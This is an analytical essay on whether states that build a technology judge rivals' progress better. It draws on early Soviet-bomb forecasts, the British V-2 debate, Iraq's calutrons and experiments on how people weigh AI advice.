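# Whether Building AI Makes States Better Judges of Their Rivals' AI

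## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Governments that compete over a technology have to estimate how far their rivals have got with it, usually from little evidence, because rivals hide their work. Errors in either direction are expensive and sometimes deadly. A state that judges a rival weaker than later evidence shows it to be (an underestimate) may find itself exposed, while a state that judges a rival stronger than later evidence shows (an overestimate) may start a crash programme against a threat that does not exist. Some people think that a state that builds a technology itself learns how hard it is, and so judges its rivals' progress more accurately and fears them less. This idea has gained new interest with artificial intelligence (AI), as the United States and China watch each other's progress and worry about falling behind.

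### Who has made the claim

Nobody seems to have stated the whole claim in one place. The closest statement comes from Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who set up and led the Pentagon's two organisations for fielding AI, Project Maven and the Joint AI Center. Shanahan (2023), in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, told a Senate forum that he dismissed any notion that the United States had "lost" the AI race. He based this on his own experience, saying that China "faces similar challenges to the DoD in scaling AI". He blamed exaggerated claims and misunderstandings about other countries' military AI for a cycle of mutual suspicion, and he wanted talks with China to include defence officials with hands-on AI experience.

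Shanahan also told the senators that the United States "cannot afford to slow down", and he asked for bigger bets and more money. But to help Washington find out what China is doing, he asked the intelligence agencies for constantly updated assessments of Chinese and Russian AI, covering funding, organisation and war-fighting concepts. He did not suggest building more AI for that purpose.

Other writers warn against exaggerated fear of rivals but don't discuss whether building affects it. Belfield and Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns against what they call mistaken sprints and gives two cases. The first is the "missile gap", the belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States was ahead about ten to one. The second is the wartime atomic bomb. Albert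 Einstein, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard pressed for an American bomb because they feared a German one, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Belfield and Ruhl recommend collecting more intelligence and assessing it soberly. If anything, their cases count against relying on expertise, since leading experts were among the most alarmed people in both. RAND engineer Christopher Mouton makes a similar argument to Belfield and Ruhl's in RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023). He lists the "gaps" that now worry Washington, including an AI gap, and calls for discernment about which of them matter.

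### Three claims that can come apart

The view bundles together three separate claims:

1. Accuracy: building a technology makes a state's estimates of its rivals more accurate.
2. Fear: building it makes the state less afraid of them.
3. Restraint: a less frightened state holds back, by building more slowly, taking more care or agreeing to limits.

Shanahan accepts something like the first two but rejects the third, at least for AI. American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb also show how the three differ.

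*The Franck Report* (1945) was a warning sent to the US government in June 1945 by scientists working on the American bomb, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard. In the passages that Arms Control Wonk (2011) reproduces, they predicted that without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. These builders were both accurate and alarmed, and their alarm led them to argue for restraint.

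Later forecasts from people who had worked on the bomb were longer. Szilard himself told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that five would be enough, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, told a Senate committee that it would take 20 to 60 years. Time's *Science* contrasted his forecast with that of Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate at General Electric who had visited the Soviet Union the previous summer and thought three years possible. Groves was calm and badly wrong, even though he had as much hands-on experience of producing a bomb as anyone alive.

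His calm did not lead to restraint either. Nancy Gallagher, in Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* on early atomic intelligence, argues that people like Groves held on to the slow timetable for a Soviet bomb because it supported their case for keeping the monopoly and competing. The scientists who expected an early Soviet bomb were the ones who wanted international control, so the more fearful group favored restraint, the reverse of the third claim. Timothy McDonnell adds in the same roundtable that work on the American bomb continued rapidly after US teams in Europe confirmed that Germany was far behind. The Soviet Union replaced Germany as the reason for the work.

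There is some evidence on the other side. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, found that acquiring nuclear weapons makes a state more likely to answer military challenges in kind, and to have its own challenges answered, but that the effect reverses over time. That looks like states growing calmer with experience, but Horowitz measured disputes, and states may settle down for reasons unrelated to judging rivals better. For individuals, Longoni's *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity* reports that people who know less about AI more often see it as magical and are more willing to use it. Knowledge does seem to demystify AI, but in that research it reduced AI's appeal, which is different from reducing fear of somebody else's AI.

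### Four questions inside an estimate

The question "How far along are they?" combines several questions. The breakdown below separates them for use in the cases that follow, but it is not an established scheme. It extends a distinction that intelligence analysts already make between capability (what a rival could produce) and intention (what it has decided to do).

1. Can the thing be done at all?
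2. How long would it take this particular rival?
3. Has the rival chosen to do it?
4. How much of it has the rival fielded?

Builders have their clearest advantage in judging whether a technology will work, but they lose it quickly. Until the summer of 1945, only people inside the Manhattan Project could know that an atomic bomb would work, but every government knew after Hiroshima.

A builder can start estimating how long a rival will take from how long the job took at home, but the forecast also requires information about the rival. Bethe and Seitz considered each country's incentives, scientific talent, technological ability, starting point and access to uranium. They knew to ask about these things because they had built a bomb, but they could not learn from that experience how good Soviet engineers were or how much uranium the Soviets could find. Many Americans relied instead on a low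 opinion of the Soviet Union; the physicist Herbert York thought it "a basically backward country", as Jackson and colleagues recount.

Another way to fill gaps in knowledge about a rival is mirror-imaging, the assumption that the rival will choose, build and organise as one's own side would. Builders are especially prone to it because they have such a vivid picture of their own side. Shanahan reasons this way when he infers that the Chinese military must struggle to spread AI through its forces because the Pentagon does. He may well be right, but he traces the Pentagon's trouble to bureaucracies designed for industrial-age hardware, and it would take evidence about China to show that its military has the same trouble.

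Building a technology helps a state least in judging a rival's choices about it. The best evidence comes from Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, which scored American, British and West German assessments of the Indian and Argentine nuclear programmes from the 1960s to the 1980s. The agencies usually described current capabilities correctly, and they admitted ignorance about intentions far more often than about capabilities. Some of their worst errors came from misjudging a choice. American and British analysts failed to foresee India's nuclear test of May 1974 partly because they assumed that India would not use foreign-supplied technology, bought under peaceful-use conditions, to make an explosive. Bollfrass also suspects mirror-imaging, since American analysts tended to explain other countries' nuclear programmes by military rivalry, perhaps because rivalry with the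 Soviets drove their own programme.

A state that has built a technology knows what to look for when estimating how much of it a rival has fielded. Missiles, for example, need launch sites and heavy transport, and testing them leaves traces. The visible marks that a programme of a given size must leave are its deployment signature. The state still has to get a camera or an agent close enough to see them.

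### Who counts as a builder

A builder is a person or organisation that has designed, produced or fielded the technology being judged. Everyone else is an outsider, including people who have only read about the technology, bought it or used it. The distinction is not clear-cut. Shanahan qualifies as a builder because he fielded AI, but that taught him more about getting software into an armed force than about training the most advanced models. Nicolas Chaillan, formerly the Pentagon's chief software officer, also qualifies. In 2021 he called the AI contest with China "already a done deal" in China's favour, as The Next Web's *China is nowhere near winning the AI race* (2021) reported with some scorn. Shanahan and Chaillan both had practical experience in the same department, yet they reached opposite verdicts. Before giving weight to either, one would want to know which of the four questions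 his work had equipped him to answer.

The claim also assumes that the experience of the people who build a technology reaches the officials who write the state's estimates. Gallagher and Joshua Rovner argue in the roundtable that officials in Washington lacked that experience after 1945, when the government pushed independent-minded scientists out of atomic policy and intelligence. Although the United States had made the bomb, officials there still agreed that the Soviets would not have one before 1953. A company's experience is even further removed from these officials, since the firm may have no duty to share it and may have commercial reasons to slant it.

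### What a fair test needs

Testing the accuracy claim requires a dated judgement specific enough to turn out wrong, and an outcome that later evidence has settled. It also requires builders and outsiders to have judged the same rival at about the same time. Without that comparison, a builder's good forecast may only mean that the rival was easy to judge.

Government estimates are the best evidence for testing the claim. The most useful are National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed judgements of the US intelligence agencies, in which individual agencies can record dissents. The US has produced them since 1950. Bollfrass used NIEs and their British and West German counterparts, and accepted only complete assessments written for high-level decision-makers. He excluded public statements because policy motives had probably shaped them.

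Scoring these judgements is still difficult. An NIE written days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964 clearly overestimated India, judging that it could have about a dozen weapons by 1970. India took two more decades to build that many. Other judgements were conditional. The British said in 1965 that India could test a device 12 to 18 months after deciding to, and the Americans said in 1966 that it could do so within a year. India formally restarted work on nuclear devices in 1972 and tested in 1974, which suggests that both estimates were somewhat too short. The West German service reported a lot of technical detail but predicted little, which, as Bollfrass remarks, gave it little opportunity to be wrong. Counting only testable judgements avoids rewarding that caution. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* does this, listing for each country assessed how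 many testable judgements analysts made and what share were right.

Raw accuracy rates favour states that have built the technology. In a summary of his wider research for Good Authority, Bollfrass calculates that British and American estimates of nuclear programmes were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European services erred in half of theirs. Britain and the United States had built nuclear weapons, and the continental services he studied, those of West and East Germany, served states that had not. But the Americans also had by far the greatest reach in collecting intelligence, and they shared material with the British through an arrangement that excluded West Germany. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of better evidence. West Germany's record on Argentina has the same problem. Its service knew Argentina's capabilities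 unusually well for one with modest means, and a German firm had built Argentina's first power reactor. Building reactors may have sharpened German judgement, or having Germans on site may simply have let them see more.

A deeper difficulty is that states build hardest where they already fear a rival, as the United States did against Germany in 1942. In a comparison of states that build with states that don't, the builders will therefore look more fearful even if building reduces their fear. Researchers can address this by following the same people before and after they gain experience, or by comparing people who build the technology with people who don't inside one fearful state. Dissents in National Intelligence Estimates sometimes allow the second comparison.

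Builders may also have a reason to exaggerate the threat from rivals. Programme managers who need money have a motive to oversell their projects, and a menacing rival makes this easier. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* documents such overselling across decades of American weapons. Threat inflation means presenting a rival as more dangerous than the available evidence supports. Swaine (2022), in *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military*, finds it common in American assessments of China, and lists distorted evidence and worst-case framing among its signs. But a high estimate may not be dishonest, or even mistaken about the most likely case. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, analysts of Soviet forces sometimes deliberately leaned towards the most plausible worst case, because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat and an overestimate only more protection than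 was needed. Such estimates reflect what the analysts thought it prudent to prepare for, so scoring them as forecasts would make the analysts look like worse judges than they were.

Finally, the famous cases are a poor sample of intelligence estimates. People remember the missile gap and Iraq's missing weapons because large policies followed from them and, as Bollfrass points out, because inquiries and journalists look for failures and overlook ordinary correct estimates. He finds that since the 1960s agencies have underestimated nuclear programmes ten times as often as they have overestimated them. Earlier studies of American forecasts found that they tended to overestimate, and *Misunderestimation* (2006) describes an uneven record with errors in both directions, so the typical direction of error probably depends on which judgements researchers count.

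Whether agencies tend to overestimate or underestimate their rivals matters a good deal to the claim. If building mostly teaches people that a technology is hard, it will lower their estimates of rivals, which improves accuracy only where those estimates were too high. Where agencies already tend to underestimate, the same lesson would make them less worried and less accurate, as Groves was about the Soviet bomb.

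## The case that building improves judgement

People who have built a technology know things that never appear in a rival's announcements, such as which steps usually fail, how long it takes to get past them, and what the organisers of a demonstration probably left out to make it go smoothly. They should therefore be harder to impress when a rival shows off a new machine. They will want to know how often it works, whether a factory can make a thousand of them and how many earlier versions broke, and will believe only as much of the claim as the answers support.

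In theory, building improves judgement because nobody can write down everything needed to make a complicated technology work. Outsiders see only the written part, so they underestimate the work that remains and trust published results more than the people who produced them do. Building corrects both mistakes, so a state with its own builders should make longer, more realistic estimates of a rival's timetable and panic less over the rival's successes. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons.

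### What the plans leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, such as riding a bicycle. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons also depends on it, in an essay reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They began with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first American bombs, whose founders badly misjudged the job.

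The physicists already understood the principle of the bomb, and they thought the hard part would be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium for it. Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. John Manley's first plan, from late 1942, had room for 43 people, including secretaries.

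Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The military had no gun that could fire two pieces of uranium together fast enough and still fit in a bomber, so the laboratory had to design one. In 1944, the physicists found that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had tested, so they had to abandon one of their two designs and develop a much harder one. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that technological skill had mattered as much as nuclear physics.

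Few people alive understood the theory better than these physicists, but their first staffing plan was too small by a factor of about seventy. An analyst who knows a technology only from its literature could easily underestimate the staff a rival needs in the same way, and so expect the rival to finish sooner than it will.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then the designers had some of the fastest computers in the world, but they insisted that their programs left out important physics and that they relied on judgement to fill the gaps. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. The designers had a motive to stress judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a ban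 is easier to accept if computers can replace experience. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have liked to say that their programs were enough.

The history of other countries' bombs supports the same conclusion. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave the Soviets a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy the design and still needed four years. Yuli Khariton, who led the team, said that its members had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain took five years, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a proven design, and Pakistan then spent several years learning to make it work.

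After the 1991 Gulf War, weapons builders got to examine another country's programme directly, when international inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear project and seized its documents. Iraq had money, computing power and plenty of specialised equipment from Western companies. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, lists what a country needs for a bomb, including scientists, processing plants, money and a test site, and discusses how much tacit knowledge matters on top of these. An analyst working from such a list might have thought Iraq had nearly finished. David Dorn, a leading American weapons designer, judged its five designs "all primitive", though each was better than the last, and the inspectors found that the project's great weakness was a shortage of skilled people. Experience helped the experts recognise a poor design,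 but even with the documents in front of them they disagreed about how close Iraq had come to a bomb.

A builder's own timetable can also mislead. The United States took about three years to make an atomic bomb, and every later programme whose dates MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish took longer. But the Americans then needed seven years to get from their first atomic test to their first thermonuclear one, while the Soviets needed four, the British five and the Chinese three. Only France, at eight, was slower. MacKenzie and Spinardi suspect that tacit knowledge matters less at this stage, and later countries also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. An American who expected other countries to take as long as the United States had would therefore generally have expected their atomic bombs too early and, except for France's, their hydrogen bombs too late.

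Weapons builders also disagree about whether beginners could make a bomb. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with the right nuclear material could make a crude one using ordinary tools. Teller, who had as much experience of weapons work, dismissed the idea as a myth. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis that stressed how many different skills such a group would need.

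### Why distance makes a technology look surer

The second part of the theory comes from Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent years studying how physicists settle disputes. He noticed that scientists who repeat an experiment and get a different result can't just declare the original wrong, because they may have done the experiment badly. Whether they did it well depends on skills that nobody can fully write down, so the argument can go on indefinitely. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he said that in science, as in love, "distance lends enchantment". Scientists who work at the bench know about this uncertainty, but everyone else sees a published result with most of the doubt removed.

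MacKenzie's book has a good example. In the 1980s, researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed a microchip called VIPER and tried to prove mathematically that its design was correct. The *New Scientist* called it "the mathematically perfect chip". A businessman put much of his small firm's capital into technology licensed from the ministry. Computer scientists in Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, who knew what such a proof involved, sharply criticised the claim. The chip sold badly, and the businessman sued the ministry.

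Televised success can have the same effect. During the 1991 Gulf War, viewers were reassured by pictures of American Patriot missiles launching at incoming Iraqi Scuds. The pictures could not show a small error in how the Patriot's software represented time. On 25 February, that error caused a battery to miss a Scud aimed at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia without firing, and 28 American soldiers died. Engineers had already found the error, but the corrected software did not arrive until the next day.

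MacKenzie found a more complicated pattern in his history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who designed and tested guidance systems doubted the official accuracy figures, partly because American test missiles flew west across the Pacific, while missiles fired in a war would have flown north over the Arctic. Officers and officials who were committed to the missiles but hadn't produced the figures had far fewer doubts. Supporters of manned bombers doubted the missiles most. One of them was Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, who made missile accuracy a campaign issue, according to a university reading group's account, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007).

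In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) rejected as too simple the expectation that the people closest to a technology trust it most and the ignorant fear it. As distance from the technology increases, uncertainty starts high among its makers, drops among committed users and rises again among opponents. MacKenzie named the dip the certainty trough.

The trough matters for judging rivals because the officials who buy and command weapons are often the ones who decide how to respond to a rival's weapons. Someone who has never watched a guidance system fail has little reason to doubt an accuracy figure, whether Soviet or American. But this extends MacKenzie's finding beyond his evidence, which concerned people's confidence in their own side's weapons. The finding is also about certainty, and an engineer who isn't sure that a rival's missile works isn't sure that it will fail either. A builder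 may therefore give a wider range of estimates than an outsider, without giving a lower one.

MacKenzie also did not show that the makers' doubts about accuracy were justified, since nobody has fired these missiles in a nuclear war. A better check is what happened at the weapons laboratories after 1958, when the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years. Designers came to rely on and trust their computer programs more, especially as some senior staff left. One of them told MacKenzie and Spinardi that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how much ageing weakened many of their weapons. The designers' judgement had become less accurate with less hands-on work, even though their confidence had grown.

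In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Robert Evans distinguish between two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work themselves, while people with interactional expertise can't but have spent enough time among those who do to discuss it competently. The distinction was developed to decide who should have a say in technical decisions, but it applies to intelligence as well. If interactional expertise is enough, analysts can acquire it by talking to builders, as CIA analysts of Soviet missiles did with American contractors. The state would still need builders its analysts could talk to, but the analysts wouldn't have to be builders themselves.

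### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, allow a nearly fair comparison, because some of the forecasters had built the American bomb and some hadn't.

| Forecaster | Worked on the American bomb? | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | Yes | June 1945 | 1948 or 1949 |
| Leo Szilard | Yes | October 1945 | 1951 |
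| Leslie Groves | Yes | Late 1945 | 1965 at the earliest |
| Irving Langmuir | No | Late 1945 | 1948 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | Yes | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA | No | July 1949 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Bethe had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Seitz had also worked for the Manhattan Project. They asked what any determined industrial country would need, allowed somewhat more time than the American project had taken, and counted it as an advantage that everyone now knew a bomb would work. Their estimate of five years turned out to be about two years too long. But MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology suggests that their reasoning was sound, since the Soviets took four years and the British and French took five each.

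Groves based his forecast on materials and industry. He thought that the United States and Britain had secured most of the world's good uranium ore, and that Soviet factories could not make equipment to the necessary precision. He was drawing directly on his experience, having organised the buying of the ore and watched the best engineering firms in America struggle to build the plants. But the Soviets seized about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and they found more uranium in eastern Germany and Central Asia. Their industry also managed the work, at enormous cost and under a government that gave the bomb priority over almost everything else.

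The CIA made its forecast last and had the most time to gather evidence. In July 1949, less than two months before the first Soviet test, it gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and it repeated this in a memorandum on 20 September, three weeks after the test. Its analysts had very little information from inside the Soviet programme and relied heavily on estimates of how much uranium the Soviets could obtain. Those estimates were too low, as Groves's had been.

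This gives some support to the view that hands-on experience improves judgement. Bethe and Seitz forecast more accurately than the CIA despite having three years' less information. Szilard beat the CIA too. But Groves was also a builder, and his forecast was by far the worst. Langmuir, who hadn't worked on the bomb but had seen some Soviet science for himself, missed by only a year.

The builders disagreed mainly about what the Soviets were capable of, and less about how hard a bomb was to make. Groves had only assumptions about Soviet ability, and his experience of how hard the work had been probably made them seem more convincing. Someone who has seen the best companies in the country barely manage a job will easily believe that a poorer country can't do it at all. Here the lesson of tacit knowledge, that the work is harder than it looks on paper, was misleading. The scientists' experience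 may have been a better guide because they knew how much of the original effort had gone into finding out what would work. The American government published a good deal of what they had found in August 1945. The Smyth Report, its official history of the project, disclosed that the plutonium and enriched uranium routes had both produced usable material for a bomb, so a later programme could safely concentrate on one of them.

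The material Fuchs passed to the Soviets through espionage gave them the confidence to pursue fewer designs at once, but Khariton said that it did not substantially reduce the experimental work. It might explain why they took four years to build a bomb instead of five, but not why they took four instead of the twenty Groves forecast.

Motives also complicate the comparison, because the scientists' short timetable and Groves's long one each suited the policy its author favoured. The CIA had no such stake in a late date, yet its forecast was still wrong by four years, so motives can't be the whole explanation. A handful of forecasts about one bomb isn't enough to show how much of the scientists' success came from their experience and how much from a policy preference that happened to favour an accurate forecast.

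### Experiments on trusting AI

There is some experimental evidence on how knowledge of AI affects people's judgement of it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most of these rounds they then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst, which they were free to follow or ignore. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct, and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training.

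They also scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and their experience of programming or using it. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent in the middle of the scale and 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it more sensibly.

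The evidence for the last part is weaker than those three figures make it seem. The 16 percent is the value of the fitted curve at the maximum possible score of 1, but the highest actual score was about 0.9, and three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31. At the highest actual scores, the published equation gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for complete beginners. The same equation puts the peak at about 0.42, so for most of the sample, more background went with more deference to the machine, although the raw averages peaked earlier, near 0.2.

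People were sometimes right to change their answers, because the advice was sometimes correct. When an AI persuaded people who had done badly in the practice rounds to change their minds, they were right to do so about half the time if they had little background in AI, and nearly 70 percent of the time if they had a lot. This is the clearest sign in the experiment that knowing more about a technology improves judgement.

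Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets scored nearly twice as high on the quiz about AI.

In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent. The cadets were no better at recognising correct advice, which the two groups rejected about equally often, 44.4 and 45.1 percent of the time. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing, while the civilians in this sample hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Builders are supposed to judge a rival's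 claims in much the same way, by asking how well a system has been tested before believing it.

It is less clear that knowledge of AI produced the habit. When Kahn and colleagues controlled for several differences between the groups, being at West Point still reduced the predicted chance of following wrong advice from 18.2 percent to 8.3 percent, but a background in AI made no detectable difference. Military training, the cadets' nationality or the kind of student who goes to West Point could explain the gap. The civilians came from nine countries, and they took the test before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

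Hardly anyone in either experiment had built AI in the relevant sense. A person could score well by programming, using AI products and hearing about them from friends, without ever having trained a model or fielded a system. The experiments also measured how far people relied on an algorithm's advice about an aircraft, not how well they estimated another country's AI. Someone who sensibly ignores bad advice from a machine may still be poor at judging what a rival laboratory can do. The middle of the curve is a reason to doubt that a modest national AI programme will produce better estimates, because an official who has used a few AI tools and sat through some briefings is probably closer to the overconfident beginner than to the expert.

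The cadets' opinions also bear on whether knowledge makes people less afraid. They were much less likely than the civilians to call AI sinister and more likely to find it exciting, but they were also more likely to call it dangerous. The share who agreed that it was dangerous exceeded the share who disagreed by 36 percentage points among the cadets and 16 among the civilians.

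## The case that building distorts judgement

The West Point cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did and were also more likely to call it dangerous. This fits the view that building distorts judgement. People who hold that view argue that builders know their own programme extremely well but usually have little evidence about a rival's, so they fill the gaps from experience. Because that experience is vivid and detailed, they may not notice how much their estimate relies on it.

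Building AI can distort a state's judgement of a rival's AI in four ways. Builders may assume that the rival wants what they want, or that it will use the design they used. They may take their own success as proof that the rival can succeed. Their budgets may also depend on the rival looking dangerous. This view implies that a builder's mistakes about a rival will reflect the builder's own programme, not that builders always exaggerate. An engineer who has failed at something may decide too quickly that a rival will fail as well.

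### Assuming the rival wants the same weapons

In 1955, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, far more than it ever built. In *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge), Kyle Balzer, a historian of nuclear strategy, blames mirror-imaging. American planners relied on long-range bombers, so the estimators assumed Soviet planners would want a large fleet too. But the Soviet Union had little experience of long-range bombing. After the German invasion of 1941, its leaders worried most about another attack through Central Europe, and from 1945 until the early 1960s they spent more on air defence than on long-range offensive forces. The estimators also based their projections of Soviet output on what American factories could do, which later inflated their forecasts of Soviet missiles.

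Mirror-imaging can also make a rival seem more restrained than it is. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, believed that Soviet planners were mostly reacting to American ones and might hold back if the United States did. American forces levelled off in the late 1960s, but the Soviet Union kept building, and by the early 1970s it had more and heavier missiles than the United States. Balzer favours hard competition with rivals, and other historians judge Soviet motives less harshly, but McNamara's expectation was wrong under either interpretation.

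It is harder to show that building caused these errors. Air Force officers had been flying long-range bombers since the Second World War, so they count as builders. Most CIA analysts had never worked on a bomber, but they also had the American force as a model. In Balzer's account, the estimates improved when analysts studied the Soviet side more closely. From the late 1960s, James Schlesinger and others at RAND looked at which Soviet organisations controlled the weapons and what those organisations wanted. Until 1960, for example, the Soviet army had run the long-range missiles, and it had no interest in attacking another continent.

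### Judging by the design one knows

In April 1943, the British government asked Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, to investigate reports that Germany was developing a long-range rocket. Agents' reports and aerial photographs showed objects ten or eleven metres long and about two metres across. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, everyone concerned assumed that if these were rockets they burned solid fuel, because that was the kind they understood. British rockets burned cordite, the propellant in ordinary ammunition. A solid-fuel rocket burns its fuel inside the casing that stores it, so the whole casing has to withstand hot gas, usually at thirty to eighty times atmospheric pressure. A solid-fuel rocket the size of these objects would need a great deal of steel.

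Lord Cherwell, the physicist who advised Churchill on science, was certain that the German rocket didn't exist. According to Weapons and Warfare, he reasoned that only an enormous charge of solid fuel could lift so large a rocket, and that the Germans would have to launch it from a gun or a large ramp. Since nobody had found either, he concluded that there was no rocket.

This was a good argument against a solid-fuel rocket. But the German weapon, later known as the V-2, burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. Pumps drove both from light tanks into a small combustion chamber, and only the chamber had to withstand high pressure. The V-2 had flown successfully in October 1942, six months before Sandys began his inquiry, and its crews could launch it from a small portable stand. Cherwell had considered liquid fuel but thought nobody could control the flow of gases. He seems not to have studied the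 American engineer Robert Goddard's prewar experiments with liquid-fuel rockets, or to have known that Isaac Lubbock had recently been testing liquid fuel in Britain for Shell. Lubbock's work showed how a rocket of the observed size could fly.

The solid-fuel assumption also misled people who believed the rocket was real. In 1943 they estimated that it weighed sixty tons or more and carried a warhead of up to ten tons. The V-2 actually weighed about thirteen tons and carried a one-ton warhead.

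The popular account that solid-fuel experts were misled by their experience with their own rockets is partly right. Sir Alwyn Crow, who directed Britain's work on cordite rockets, was among those who doubted the German rocket. His lecture *The Rocket as a Weapon of War in the British Forces* described the rockets of the Second World War as more a modernised version of one of the oldest weapons than a new type, which fits cordite rockets much better than the V-2. But Cherwell, the most determined sceptic, had never built a rocket, while Sandys, who had commanded an anti-aircraft rocket unit early in the war, was fairly sure that the German rocket was real.

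The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Rocket man* reports that Ewart Smith, chief engineer of armament design at Fort Halstead, a weapons establishment in Kent, argued to Churchill that long-range rockets were feasible when many doubted it. The intelligence scientist R. V. Jones, also not a rocket engineer, was unsure and kept an open mind. His memoir, *Most Secret War*, is the best-known account of the quarrel, but it should be read alongside other accounts because he was part of the quarrel and apparently clashed with Sandys regularly.

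Lubbock understood the German rocket because he had built something like it, which supports the view that hands-on experience improves judgement. But the British government had several kinds of builder to consult, and it could not have known that Lubbock's experience was the relevant kind without already knowing what the Germans were building.

### Iraq's old-fashioned uranium

When judging Iraq's nuclear programme, builders of nuclear weapons overlooked a design they knew very well. Making a uranium bomb requires separating uranium-235, the rare form that sustains an explosion, from the heavier and much more common form. One method is to send electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply so that they can be collected separately. The United States used machines of this kind, called calutrons, to enrich the uranium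 for the Hiroshima bomb, then gave them up because other methods were cheaper and used less electricity.

The United Nations inspectors who dismantled the Iraqi project after the 1991 Gulf War found that Iraq had been building calutrons on an industrial scale, a large effort that foreign intelligence agencies had missed. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the whole nuclear effort had employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. They put the calutron factory 18 to 30 months from producing enough material for a bomb. A Los Angeles Times article (1991), written as the first discoveries came out, reported that "knowledgeable people" thought Iraq would have tested a bomb by the end of that year if not for the war.

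The explanation at the time was that calutrons were obsolete. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, neither the United States nor Russia believed any country would use them for a bomb. Even the CIA's *Iraq* (2002) called the technique antiquated, while judging it the most successful of Iraq's pre-war enrichment methods.

The Americans had abandoned calutrons because they wanted a great deal of enriched uranium at a reasonable price. Iraq needed only enough for a few bombs and had to avoid attention. Calutrons suited it because the scientific literature described them more fully than any other method, and because Iraq could build them without getting exotic equipment past export controls. The nuclear powers were watching for more advanced methods. So knowing that calutrons were a poor choice for the United States made it harder to see that they were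 a sensible choice for Iraq.

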